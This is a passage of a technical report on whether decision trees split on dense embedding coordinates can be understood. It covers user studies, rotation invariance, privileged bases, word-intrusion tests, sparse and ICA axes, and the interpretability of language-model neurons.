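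The depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to reach to answer the question had the strongest influence on time and difficulty. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. The number of leaves mattered more for tasks that required reading a larger part of the tree than for classifying one animal. When respondents rated the difficulty of entire trees, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying these results to large trees, since respondents found none of the trees in the study difficult on average.

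They also asked respondents to rate, on a scale from −3 to 3, which of two displays was easier to understand. Respondents preferred a drawn tree to an indented text version by an average of 2.31 points, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92 points. They preferred having the shallower branches on the left to a random order by only 0.56 points, and almost half saw no difference.

For small models, a better layout may mainly save time. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), people predicted the output of a set of rules with nearly perfect accuracy in every layout. They took over 40 seconds on average when the features were not aligned across the rules, and about 19 seconds less when they were. Other formats may also be easier to understand than trees. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table,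 tree and rule* (2011) compared tables, trees and rules with business students who had never used any of them, and the results favoured tables.

### Following a tree whose inputs have no names

In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the inputs were labeled only with letters, and people still simulated the tree correctly 77% of the time. This suggests that people can follow a tree's steps even when its inputs mean nothing to them, and we would expect the same for a small tree on the coordinates of an embedding.

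The experiment doesn't show whether names would have helped, because no group saw the same trees with named inputs. Respondents in the animal study scored 97.6% on classification, but their trees were small and many respondents were specialists, so the difference may have nothing to do with names. Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare a small tree that had meaningful names with the same tree with meaningless ones. The average preference for meaningful names was 1.54 points on the scale from −3 to 3. This is good evidence that people find named inputs easier to understand, but it measures their opinion of two pictures, not their performance.

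These experiments did not test whether a decision was reasonable, and participants could not have judged that with letters as inputs. Some researchers tell participants to ignore the question. The user study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) used models trained on real data, but its instructions said that the answers depended only on the structure of each model. They warned that this structure might not reflect reality and asked people to "please ignore any such issues".

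That instruction makes sense in a test of whether people can read a model, but the defence attorney needs much of what it leaves out. If the risk score comes from a tree with the test "a > 50", the attorney can check that the computer followed the correct branch. But to object that the test is unfair or irrelevant, the attorney must know whether a is the client's age, number of convictions or postcode.

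A recent experiment comes closer to testing a tree on an embedding. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network condensed the screen images into 16 numbers, F1 to F16, and a decision tree learned to imitate the agent's choices from these numbers. Fifty people looked at game states and a tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. Each person answered four questions and rated their trust in the tree.

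The study adds little to the evidence on accuracy, because the paper charts the responses without stating an overall score in the text. Readers also can't repeat the task, because the printed tree begins with a test on F13, but the values listed for the four questions cover only features 2, 4 and 12. The printed trees stop at a depth of three to keep them readable, while the game scores in the paper are for the full trees.

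The paper's examples are more useful because they show what a short path looks like when the features have no names. One path in Ms. Pac-Man checks that F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08, and then chooses action 7. The researchers asked a language model to turn this path into a reason that made sense in the game. Its output said the agent chose action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold", which only repeats the test on F13. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted features have no explicit meaning.

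They also trained trees for a moon-landing game, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. On one path, the tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a threshold. A reader who knows that the main engine slows the descent can see why this makes sense, and could object if the tree fired it while the craft was rising. Readers can't judge the first path this way, even though both paths take three comparisons to follow.

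Experiments on tree reading therefore can't show whether the coordinates of an embedding have meanings that people could learn. That requires a different kind of experiment, such as a word intrusion test, in which people look for the odd word among one coordinate's top words.

### From small models to large ones

The models in these studies had to be small enough for people to finish the tasks. Slack and colleagues dropped a planned data set with ten inputs after the survey took too long in pilot tests.

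The gap in arithmetic per decision between trees and networks should widen as the models grow. If each test takes three operations, as in the example from Slack and colleagues, a path of 20 tests takes about 62, however large the rest of the tree is. That is still below the level at which their participants failed. An ordinary fully connected network uses nearly all of its weights for every input, so its arithmetic grows with its total size. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) includes a pole-balancing network with 67,329 parameters, and a person would have to do tens of thousands of multiplications to work out one of its decisions. But another network with only 79 parameters earned the same perfect reward, so comparing a small tree with the larger network would exaggerate the tree's advantage.

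A person who can trace one path through a huge tree doesn't necessarily understand the whole tree. In the animal study, people considered trees harder as they gained leaves, and the largest tree had only 11. These results also don't carry over to tree ensembles. At three operations per test, following one case through the 500 trees of depth 6 in Liu and colleagues' ensemble would take roughly 10,000 operations.

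These experiments also leave out the work of computing an embedding. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, a computer had already calculated the features, so participants only had to compare them with thresholds.

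## Why the coordinates of a dense embedding have no fixed meaning

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, nobody could say what feature F13 measured. The coordinates of many dense embeddings are hard to interpret because the training objective depends only on how the vectors lie relative to one another. The same vectors written with different axes fit the objective equally well. But a threshold split tests a single coordinate, so what it tests depends on which axes are used.

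### The symmetry in word2vec

Word2vec learns a word vector for each word, which represents the word itself, and a context vector, which represents it as a neighbour of other words. If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix W and the context vectors are the rows of a matrix C, the product WCᵀ contains the dot product of every word vector with every context vector. Two of the training objectives in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), the basic one and a faster one that uses noise words, depend on the vectors only through these dot products.

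A rotation multiplies every vector by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which is a matrix for which QQᵀ is the identity. (This definition also allows mirror images.) If we rotate both sets of vectors, then

(WQ)(CQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀCᵀ = WCᵀ

Every dot product stays the same, and therefore so does the loss. An embedding method with this property is rotation-invariant.

Here is an example with two coordinates. Suppose "apricot" has the word vector (2, 1), its neighbour "jam" has the context vector (1, 2), and the noise word "Tolstoy" has the context vector (−1, 1). The dot products with "apricot" are 4 and −1, so the loss is −log σ(4) − log σ(1) = 0.33. Now take the rotation

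```
Q = | 0.6  −0.8 |
    | 0.8   0.6 |
```

The three vectors become (2, −1), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 1.4). The dot products are still 4 and −1, and the loss is still 0.33. But the second coordinate of "apricot" has changed from 1 to −1, so a tree that tests "coordinate 2 > 0" would send the word down the other branch.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the text itself determines. If the vectors have enough coordinates, the best value for each dot product is

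w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Here k is the number of noise words per real neighbour, and PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. The text therefore determines a target for every dot product but not for the individual coordinates. This leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the coordinates, because a rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, or 44,850 for a typical 300-coordinate word2vec embedding.

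The objective also allows changes that are not rotations. If we multiply W by any invertible matrix S and C by the transpose of S⁻¹, WCᵀ stays the same, and so does the loss. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that such a change can alter the cosine similarities between words. Only rotations and uniform scaling preserve these similarities for every embedding. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model with Rectification* (2018) therefore treats rotations as the only harmless ambiguity. Carrington and colleagues note that adding a penalty on the size of both matrices rules out the changes that alter similarities, but still allows rotations.

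### Embeddings trained on cosine similarity

Models that embed images or whole passages usually have a contrastive objective like EmbeddingGemma's, based on the cosine similarities of matching and mismatched pairs. The same symmetry applies here. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2025), in *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning*, write it out for two encoders, the networks that turn images and texts into vectors. If we multiply an image vector x and a text vector y by the same orthogonal matrix U, then

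(Ux)·(Uy) = xᵀUᵀUy = x·y

The lengths don't change either, so the cosine similarity is the same. If each encoder ends with a matrix multiplication, we can build the rotation into the final matrices without adding parameters.

Even ideal training would not remove this ambiguity. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that, under some assumptions about the data, an encoder that minimizes a common contrastive loss recovers the factors that generated the data, but only up to a rotation. For example, if a set of images varies only in the position, size and brightness of an object, an encoder could recover all three factors perfectly, and each coordinate could still be a mixture of them.

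### What a rotation does to a threshold split

Suppose x is the original vector and x′ = xQ is the rotated one. The new coordinate j is

x′ⱼ = Q₁ⱼx₁ + Q₂ⱼx₂ + … + Q_dⱼx_d

A threshold split on x′ⱼ is therefore a test on a weighted sum of all the old coordinates, called an oblique split. With the matrix above, "new coordinate 1 > 1.5" means "0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ > 1.5". If the old coordinate 1 happened to measure how closely a word relates to food, no single new coordinate would measure this. With 768 coordinates and a random rotation, each new coordinate mixes all 768 old ones, with weights typically around 1/√768, or 0.036.

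Retraining an embedding can change its coordinates while leaving the similarities between words almost the same. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec 128 times on separately shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. The cosine similarity of "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782 in the first three runs and 0.6837 in the last, but the vectors as a whole had a different random orientation each time. A decision tree trained on the vectors from one run would be of little use on the vectors from another, and a new tree would need different coordinates and thresholds. A classifier that gives each word the label of its nearest neighbours would change much less.

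Trees built on named features are also unstable. Deleting one of the eight email messages produced a different tree, but a person could read it as easily as the old one. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) warns that even if we interpret a coordinate of a word embedding, the interpretation may be lost when we retrain the model. He also shows that if two runs give nearly the same cosine similarities between words, then under mild conditions their vectors differ by a nearly orthogonal matrix.

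The embeddings of separately developed models can also be close to rotations of one another. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families, which embed both images and text, and which had different architectures and training data. After the researchers subtracted the average vector from each embedding, a single rotation approximately converted one model's image vectors into another's. The same rotation worked for text, though they had fitted it only to images.

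But some pairs of models differ by more than a rotation. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports a test on two independently trained encoders for satellite data. After the best rotation, a vector from one encoder retrieved its partner from the other in only 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 0.25% by chance. A more general linear map raised this to between 28% and 32%. For encoders like these, a new training run may change the distances as well as the axes, which makes a tree's old rules even less likely to work.

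### A diagonal boundary takes a staircase

A tree can approximate an oblique split with many threshold splits. For example, if points are spread evenly over a unit square and the class is "yes" when x₂ > x₁, the single oblique split x₂ − x₁ > 0 classifies every point correctly. A tree limited to threshold splits needs many of them to approximate the same diagonal boundary.

A threshold split can only cut the square vertically or horizontally. A tree can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width, then split each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. This gives 2k leaves and a staircase-shaped boundary. In each strip the tree misclassifies two triangles, each with two sides of length 1/(2k). Their combined area is 1/(4k²), so the total error over k strips is 1/(4k).

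No tree with the same number of leaves does better. The leaves of any tree are rectangles, so they divide the diagonal into at most one piece per leaf. If a piece has width a, its leaf must contain the whole a-by-a square around that piece. The diagonal cuts this square in half and the leaf has only one class, so it misclassifies an area of at least a²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when they are all equal. With L leaves this gives an error of 1/(2L), the same as the staircase.

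| Leaves | Lowest possible error | Tests on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 4 |
| 50 | 1% | 6 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 9 |

The last column assumes that the tree finds the right strip by repeatedly halving the range of x₁. A path of six tests is still easy to follow, but a person would have to look at many leaves to notice that the whole tree only compares x₁ with x₂. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, the boundary lines up with an axis, so the tree needs only one split and two leaves.

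### A concept spread over many coordinates

The problem gets much worse with more coordinates. Suppose the d coordinates of an embedding are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that the concept is spread evenly over them, so the class is "yes" if x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d > 0. One oblique split again separates the classes exactly.

The best single threshold split is "xⱼ > 0", and by symmetry any coordinate will do. To find its accuracy, we can look at the plane that contains the axis of xⱼ and the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The cosine of the angle θ between them is 1/√d. The split and the concept disagree only for points between their two boundary lines, which make up a fraction θ/π of all points. The split is therefore right with probability

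1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(1/√d)/π

The best possible first question has an accuracy of 75% with d = 2 coordinates, 53.2% with d = 100 and 51.1% with d = 768, barely above the 50% of a coin toss.

Adding tests improves a tree's accuracy slowly. A path with m tests can involve at most m coordinates. Even with the exact values of m coordinates, the tree could be right with probability at most 1/2 + arcsin(√(m/d))/π. For d = 768, this gives the following limits.

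| Tests per path | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% |
| 20 | 55.2% |
| 384 | 75.0% |
| 695 | 90.0% |

A full tree with 20 tests on every path has over a million leaves, and it would still be wrong on almost 45% of cases.

An even spread is the worst case for a single split. If the concept points in a random direction, some of the 768 coordinates have larger weights than others. The largest is typically about 0.12, and the best single split is right about 54% of the time. Real data can be much easier. The coordinates of an embedding don't follow independent bell curves, and if few cases lie near the boundary between the classes, a tree may need only a few splits. These figures therefore show how badly a tree can do when the axes don't match the concept, but they don't predict its accuracy on a real embedding.

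### What a rotation keeps and what it loses

A rotation loses no information, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it. It keeps all distances between vectors, so every case has the same nearest neighbours. It also preserves linear separability, because if the rule a·x > t separates two classes before the rotation, then (aQ)·(xQ) > t separates them afterwards. A linear classifier can therefore do equally well with any set of axes.

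Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, used this freedom to make a coordinate meaningful. They calculated a rotation that made the first coordinate of a word embedding track a chosen property, such as whether a word is positive or negative. They then used this coordinate to score words not used to find the rotation. The resulting rankings agreed with English word lists at 0.62 for sentiment and 0.60 for concreteness, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no relationship. The rotation added no information, so the original embedding already contained these properties, but not necessarily on any one axis.

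Rotating a tree's inputs can leave it with tests that have no names, longer paths, and rules that change when it is retrained. Rotating the columns of a table of patients' ages and blood pressures could do the same damage, but nobody has a reason to do that because the people who took the measurements chose axes they understood.

Rotating an embedding at random is unlikely to make its coordinates easier to interpret overall. Zobnin scored each coordinate of a word embedding by whether similar words had similar values on it. He proved that no rotation changes the average score over all coordinates. By this measure, a rotation can make some coordinates easier to interpret only by making others harder.

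### When training makes some axes special

Even when the objective is symmetric, other parts of the model or its training can treat some axes differently, so the coordinates of a trained model aren't necessarily arbitrary. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Single coordinates in a privileged basis can carry meaning, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

The coordinates depend partly on the directions of the vectors that training starts from, which are usually random. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that if we rotate the starting point and the objective together, every later step of stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common training method, rotates with them. Gradient descent therefore adds no preference for particular axes and carries over the orientation of the starting values. Reusing the same starting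 values may make the axes more repeatable, but it gives them no meaning. Rettenmeier warns that replacing the random parts of training with fixed ones would create "a false sense of reliability".

The popular training method Adam does depend on the axes. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides the parameter's step by the square root of that average. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Adam scales both entries to the same size, so its first step is along (1, 1), ignoring sign and length. The rotation Q turns the same gradient into (5, 0), for which Adam steps along (1, 0). In the original axes, that step is along (0.6, 0.8), not (1, 1). *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) explains that squaring each entry permanently discards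 information about how the entries vary together.

Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that training with Adam produces an equivalent model if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, but not always if they are rotated. Rotation can also change the result with several other popular methods, but not with gradient descent or the newer method Muon. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function but had rotated weights inside their attention layers, where the model determines which tokens affect one another. With Adam, the two models diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. The choice of axes can therefore affect what a model learns, even though it doesn't change the initial loss.

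GloVe, a popular word embedding method and an alternative to word2vec, also has a loss that depends on dot products. But its standard training method adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, so its axes may be less arbitrary than the loss alone suggests.

### Outlier coordinates in transformers

The best-known example of an unexpected privileged basis comes from transformers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector. Researchers call these running sums the residual stream, and models such as EmbeddingGemma compute their embeddings from the sums after the last layer.

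*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the coordinates of this stream should be arbitrary. Each layer reads and writes through matrices, so we could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same function. We would then expect a feature of the text to be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each. But Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate.

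Elhage and colleagues found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. They also calculated the kurtosis of the vectors, which measures how common extreme values are. If the axes are arbitrary, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis was far higher in the trained model but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values depended on the particular axes.

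They then looked for the cause. One possibility was layer normalization, a step that rescales the vectors and depends slightly on the axes, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't depend on the axes. Another was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, but rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss.

They also trained new models with rotations built in. In one, a single fixed rotation separated the axes of the residual stream from the axes that every layer used for its calculations. The outliers disappeared from the stream and reappeared in the layers' axes. In another, each read from or write to the stream had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared everywhere. Both models performed essentially as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged basis to work well.

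These results suggested that Adam caused the outliers, but the researchers said they couldn't conclusively show this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides more direct evidence that Adam's running averages are the cause. It introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before calculating the averages, so that the averages no longer line up with the model's axes. This greatly reduced the kurtosis and effectively eliminated the outliers.

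However, people can't necessarily tell what an outlier coordinate represents. Kurtosis depends only on the sizes of the numbers, so it can show that an axis is special but not what the axis measures. The outliers also appeared in only a small share of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

### Nonlinear steps and ordered coordinates

A privileged basis can also come from a network's structure. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. It leaves the vector (2, 1) unchanged, but if we rotate that vector to (2, −1), the ReLU turns it into (2, 0), which is shorter. So rotating the inputs of a ReLU layer doesn't always rotate its outputs in the same way. This makes the axes special in an embedding that comes straight from a ReLU layer. If the network applies another matrix after the ReLU, the final coordinates can again be arbitrary mixtures of the ReLU's outputs.

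Some training objectives order groups of coordinates by importance. EmbeddingGemma's training, for example, also applies its losses to the first 128, 256 and 512 of its 768 coordinates, so that users can shorten the embedding. A rotation leaves such a cosine loss unchanged only if it mixes coordinates solely within each of four groups: 1 to 128, 129 to 256, 257 to 512 and 513 to 768. Coordinate 57 is therefore in the most important group, but a rotation can still mix it with the other 127 coordinates there without changing the loss.

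A stricter rule can fix every axis. Carrington and colleagues give a set of constraints that makes the solution for a word embedding unique, mainly by requiring the columns of the context matrix to be at right angles and in decreasing order of size. A related method, singular value decomposition, can choose such axes after training. Its first axis is the direction along which the word vectors are largest overall, and each later axis is the direction along which they are next largest, at right angles to all the earlier ones.

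Zobnin tested whether these axes stay the same after retraining. He trained two embeddings with 100 coordinates on the Russian Wikipedia and compared the words with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values on each coordinate. The two runs shared far more of these words on the leading new axes than on the original ones. In a range of Russian embeddings, some of the leading axes had recognizable themes, such as prepositions and conjunctions, foreign words, or surnames. But many of the later axes were nearly equal in size, so their directions were not well determined. A tree that split on one of them could still get a different rule after retraining.

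## Tests of whether single coordinates mean anything

Word intrusion is the usual test of whether an embedding's coordinates mean anything to a person. Chang and colleagues introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to check the themes a program had found in a collection of documents.

### Finding the odd word

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, give this sample question, in which a person has to pick the word that does not belong:

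naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

The answer is "identity". To write such a question, the researchers rank the vocabulary by its values on one coordinate and take the top four words. The fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of that ranking but must be in the top 10% on some other coordinate. The intruder should stand out if the coordinate has a theme. Otherwise, the five words look equally unrelated, and guessing is right 20% of the time.

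A score gives a rough estimate of the share of coordinates that have a visible theme. Suppose people always find the intruder when there is a theme, and otherwise guess with a 20% chance of being right. If a share s of the coordinates has a theme, the expected score is s + 0.2(1 − s), so s = (score − 0.2) / 0.8. A score of 60% would then mean that half of the coordinates have a theme.

Three groups compared ordinary dense vectors with altered versions of them. Faruqui and colleagues converted the dense vectors into longer ones in which many values are zero, as did Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) later in *SPINE*. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, kept the number of coordinates the same and used independent component analysis (ICA) to look for better axes. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores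 using the formula above.

| Study | Vectors | Correct answers | Estimated share with a theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Four dense sets | 57% | 46% |
| | The same sets after sparse coding | 71% | 64% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 4% |
| | GloVe after sparse coding | 28% | 10% |
| | GloVe after SPINE | 68% | 60% |
| | word2vec | 26% | 8% |
| | word2vec after sparse coding | 42% | 27% |
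| | word2vec after SPINE | 75% | 69% |
| Musil and Mareček | word2vec | 31% | 14% |
| | word2vec after ICA | 42% | 27% |

The scores for dense vectors range from 23% to 57%, and the choice of coordinates probably explains much of the difference. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 coordinates whose values varied most in each set, and two of their four sets had 50 coordinates or fewer. Subramanian and colleagues tested all 300 coordinates of the GloVe and word2vec vectors, and Musil and Mareček tested both ends of all 512 coordinates of their vectors. The lower scores therefore better represent a typical coordinate, and they suggest that people can see a theme in perhaps one dense coordinate in ten.

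For a few words, Subramanian and colleagues list the coordinates with the largest values, ignoring sign, and the top words of each coordinate. One GloVe coordinate has the top words "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational", and is among the three strongest for both "mathematics" and "remote". Another has "thousands", "residents", "palestinian" and "police", and is among the strongest for both "remote" and "internet". Each coordinate matters a great deal to the positions of the two words it is listed for, but if a tree split on it, a reader could not tell from its top words what the split was about.

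People also see patterns that have nothing to do with the coordinate. They can often find something that four of the five words have in common, and other people may even agree. Three people guessing at random would all choose the same word in 4% of questions, but the three judges of the original GloVe coordinates did so in 22%, even though their majority answer was right only 23% of the time. In Musil and Mareček's test of word2vec, all three judges agreed on the intruder in 9% of questions and on a wrong word in 12%. This is a reason to distrust names that people give to coordinates after looking at a few top words.

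### Adding zeros

Faruqui and colleagues used a method called sparse coding. It learns a dictionary of directions and writes each word's dense vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The weights become the word's new coordinates. If X holds the dense vectors, D the dictionary and A the weights, training minimizes

‖X − DA‖² + λ‖A‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The first term keeps the weighted sums close to the original vectors. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it pushes a weight to zero if that weight contributes little. The third keeps the dictionary entries from growing too large. For GloVe, the method turned 300 dense coordinates into 3,000, of which 91% were zero for a typical word.

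The second term also makes the score depend on how the new coordinates are rotated. For example, the absolute values in the vector (1, 0) add up to 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, but its absolute values add up to 1.41. Training therefore tends to produce axes on which most words have a value of zero. A coordinate that is zero for most words and large for a few is more likely to stand for something those few have in common.

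SPINE reaches a similar result with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a few active features out of many and to rebuild the original from them. Its 300 inputs feed 1,000 hidden units, whose values range from 0 to 1. One penalty applies when a unit's average value over all words exceeds 0.15. Because a unit could avoid this penalty by having the value 0.15 for every word, a second penalty adds Z(1 − Z) for each value Z. This term is 0.25 when Z is 0.5 and 0 when Z is 0 or 1, so it pushes each unit to be either on or off for a given word.

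The new coordinates were often easy to name. For "remote", the strongest coordinates that SPINE derived from word2vec included one with "villages", "hamlet" and "huts" and another with "button", "click" and "keyboard", which separated the word's two meanings. All three judges chose the same word in almost half of the SPINE questions.

SPINE's advantage over sparse coding is less certain than it appears from the table. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings partly with an automatic measure of how well top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui and colleagues had chosen the settings for sparse coding by performance on word similarity. Subramanian and colleagues also limited sparse coding to 1,000 coordinates, although Faruqui and colleagues had found that 3,000 worked best for GloVe.

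These methods change the relationships between words as well as the axes. After SPINE, the correlation between cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. Yet classifiers trained on the SPINE vectors were more accurate in nine of twelve comparisons. With 2,000 or more hidden units, the themes became even clearer, but accuracy fell severely. If each word had its own coordinate, the coordinates would be perfectly readable, but the vectors would be useless for generalizing from one word to another.

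### Finding better axes in the same space

Independent component analysis finds new axes for the data without adding coordinates. Researchers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as the voices in a recording of several people talking at once. A sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve more closely than the quantities themselves do. If each coordinate of an embedding is a mixture of several themes, the directions whose values look least like a bell curve are therefore good candidates for the themes. The method first shifts the data so that every coordinate has an average of zero, then removes the correlations between coordinates and rescales them to equal variance. Finally, it searches for the directions whose values are furthest from a bell curve and uses them as the new axes.

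In word vectors that Musil and Mareček trained on fiction, component 398 has the top words "rumble", "booming" and "roar", and component 110 has "cats", "predators" and "rats". Multiplying each word's values on these two components gives the highest products for words such as "growl", "barking" and "purr". The components behave somewhat like named features for sounds and animals, although no one specified either category in advance.

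The components were usually readable in one direction only. Musil and Mareček classified roughly seven in ten as one-sided, meaning that most words had values near zero and a smaller group had values far from zero on one side. The other components had few words far from zero, scattered on both sides, and were probably mostly noise. Which side holds the theme is arbitrary, because the algorithm can flip the sign.

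This makes the ICA score of 42% better than it looks, because the test had questions about both ends of every component. If every component had a clear theme at only one end, perfect answers for those ends and guesses for the others would give a score of only 60%. The table's estimate of 27% is a share of ends, so if no component has a theme at both ends, about 54% of the components have a theme.

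Musil and Mareček repeated the test with a language model, GPT-3.5, as the judge. It identified the intruder in 467 of 1,024 questions for ICA, 292 for the original word2vec coordinates, and 274 for principal component analysis, which orders axes by how much the data vary along them. Axes can therefore be well determined by the data without being readable. Musil and Mareček suggest that principal component analysis puts as much information as possible into the first few axes and leaves mostly noise on the others.

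Every ICA component is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the theme "sound" was already a direction in the word2vec vectors, even if no single coordinate measured it. Sparse coding and SPINE show this less directly because they add coordinates and don't reproduce the original vectors exactly.

Rotations without any rescaling can also help. Subramanian and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who rotated word vectors in 2017 to make them easier to interpret. Dufter and Schütze's method, DensRay, found a rotation that put sentiment on the first axis. Zobnin proved that no rotation changes the average interpretability of all the coordinates, but these results are consistent with his proof. He measures how much similar words tend to have similar values over the whole vocabulary, while the intrusion test depends only on which words rank highest on each coordinate, so a rotation can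 improve the top words on many axes without changing his average.

### What four words leave out

The intrusion test uses the extremes of a coordinate, but a threshold split sorts every case. SPINE was trained on 15,000 words, so the top four words on a coordinate are less than 0.03% of them. If a tree splits a dense coordinate near the middle of its range, it sends thousands of words to each side, and the theme of the top four may be a poor guide to how the two groups differ.

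The position of the threshold therefore matters as much as the theme. On a one-sided component about sounds, a threshold between the large group near zero and the small group that stands apart can be read as "is this word about sounds?" A threshold slightly below zero would divide words that have nothing to do with sounds, so the component's name would misdescribe that split. Intrusion tests don't check for this because they don't involve a threshold.

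The test can also miss a real theme. One of Musil and Mareček's components grouped the surnames of famous people whose first name is David. A judge who saw "Beckham", "Cameron" and "Letterman" might recognize only a list of surnames, and would then struggle to reject a surname that didn't belong. Coordinates that track grammar, spelling or tone could fail for similar reasons. A low score shows that people couldn't see a theme in the top words, but the coordinate may still have a consistent use.

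An embedding can be meaningful as a whole even when its individual coordinates score low. Subramanian and colleagues point out that neighbouring words in GloVe and word2vec form coherent groups. But this is little help to a person reading a tree, because the tree tests individual coordinates rather than neighbourhoods.

### Neurons inside language models

The results are more favourable for neuron activations inside language models. Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies the results by another matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons' axes are a privileged basis.

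Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs for a simple grammatical task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the beginnings of sentences such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average values. The main measure was faithfulness:

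(preference with the kept neurons − preference with none) / (full model's preference − preference with none)

Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4 points and has no preference when every neuron is set to its average. If a chosen set of neurons keeps 3.8 points of that preference, its faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. They selected the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs.

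About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The researchers needed about 100 times as many coordinates when they replaced the neuron activations with the outputs of the same MLP blocks, after the last matrix. They suggest that the activations work better because they form a privileged basis and the outputs do not. With an improved way of scoring contributions, the neurons also did as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed partly because they thought neurons were too hard to interpret.

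The experiment shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but it could still be impossible to say what those neurons represent. Arora and colleagues also provide some evidence on this question. In a task where the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

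### Can people name most neurons?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so the count allows for the one-sidedness that Musil and Mareček found in word vectors. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

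He attributes the change to newer models and better tools. One neuron in his essay responds to the Titanic, but an automated tool had also listed several unrelated functions for it. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Other neurons seem to have several functions because they expand from one pattern to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

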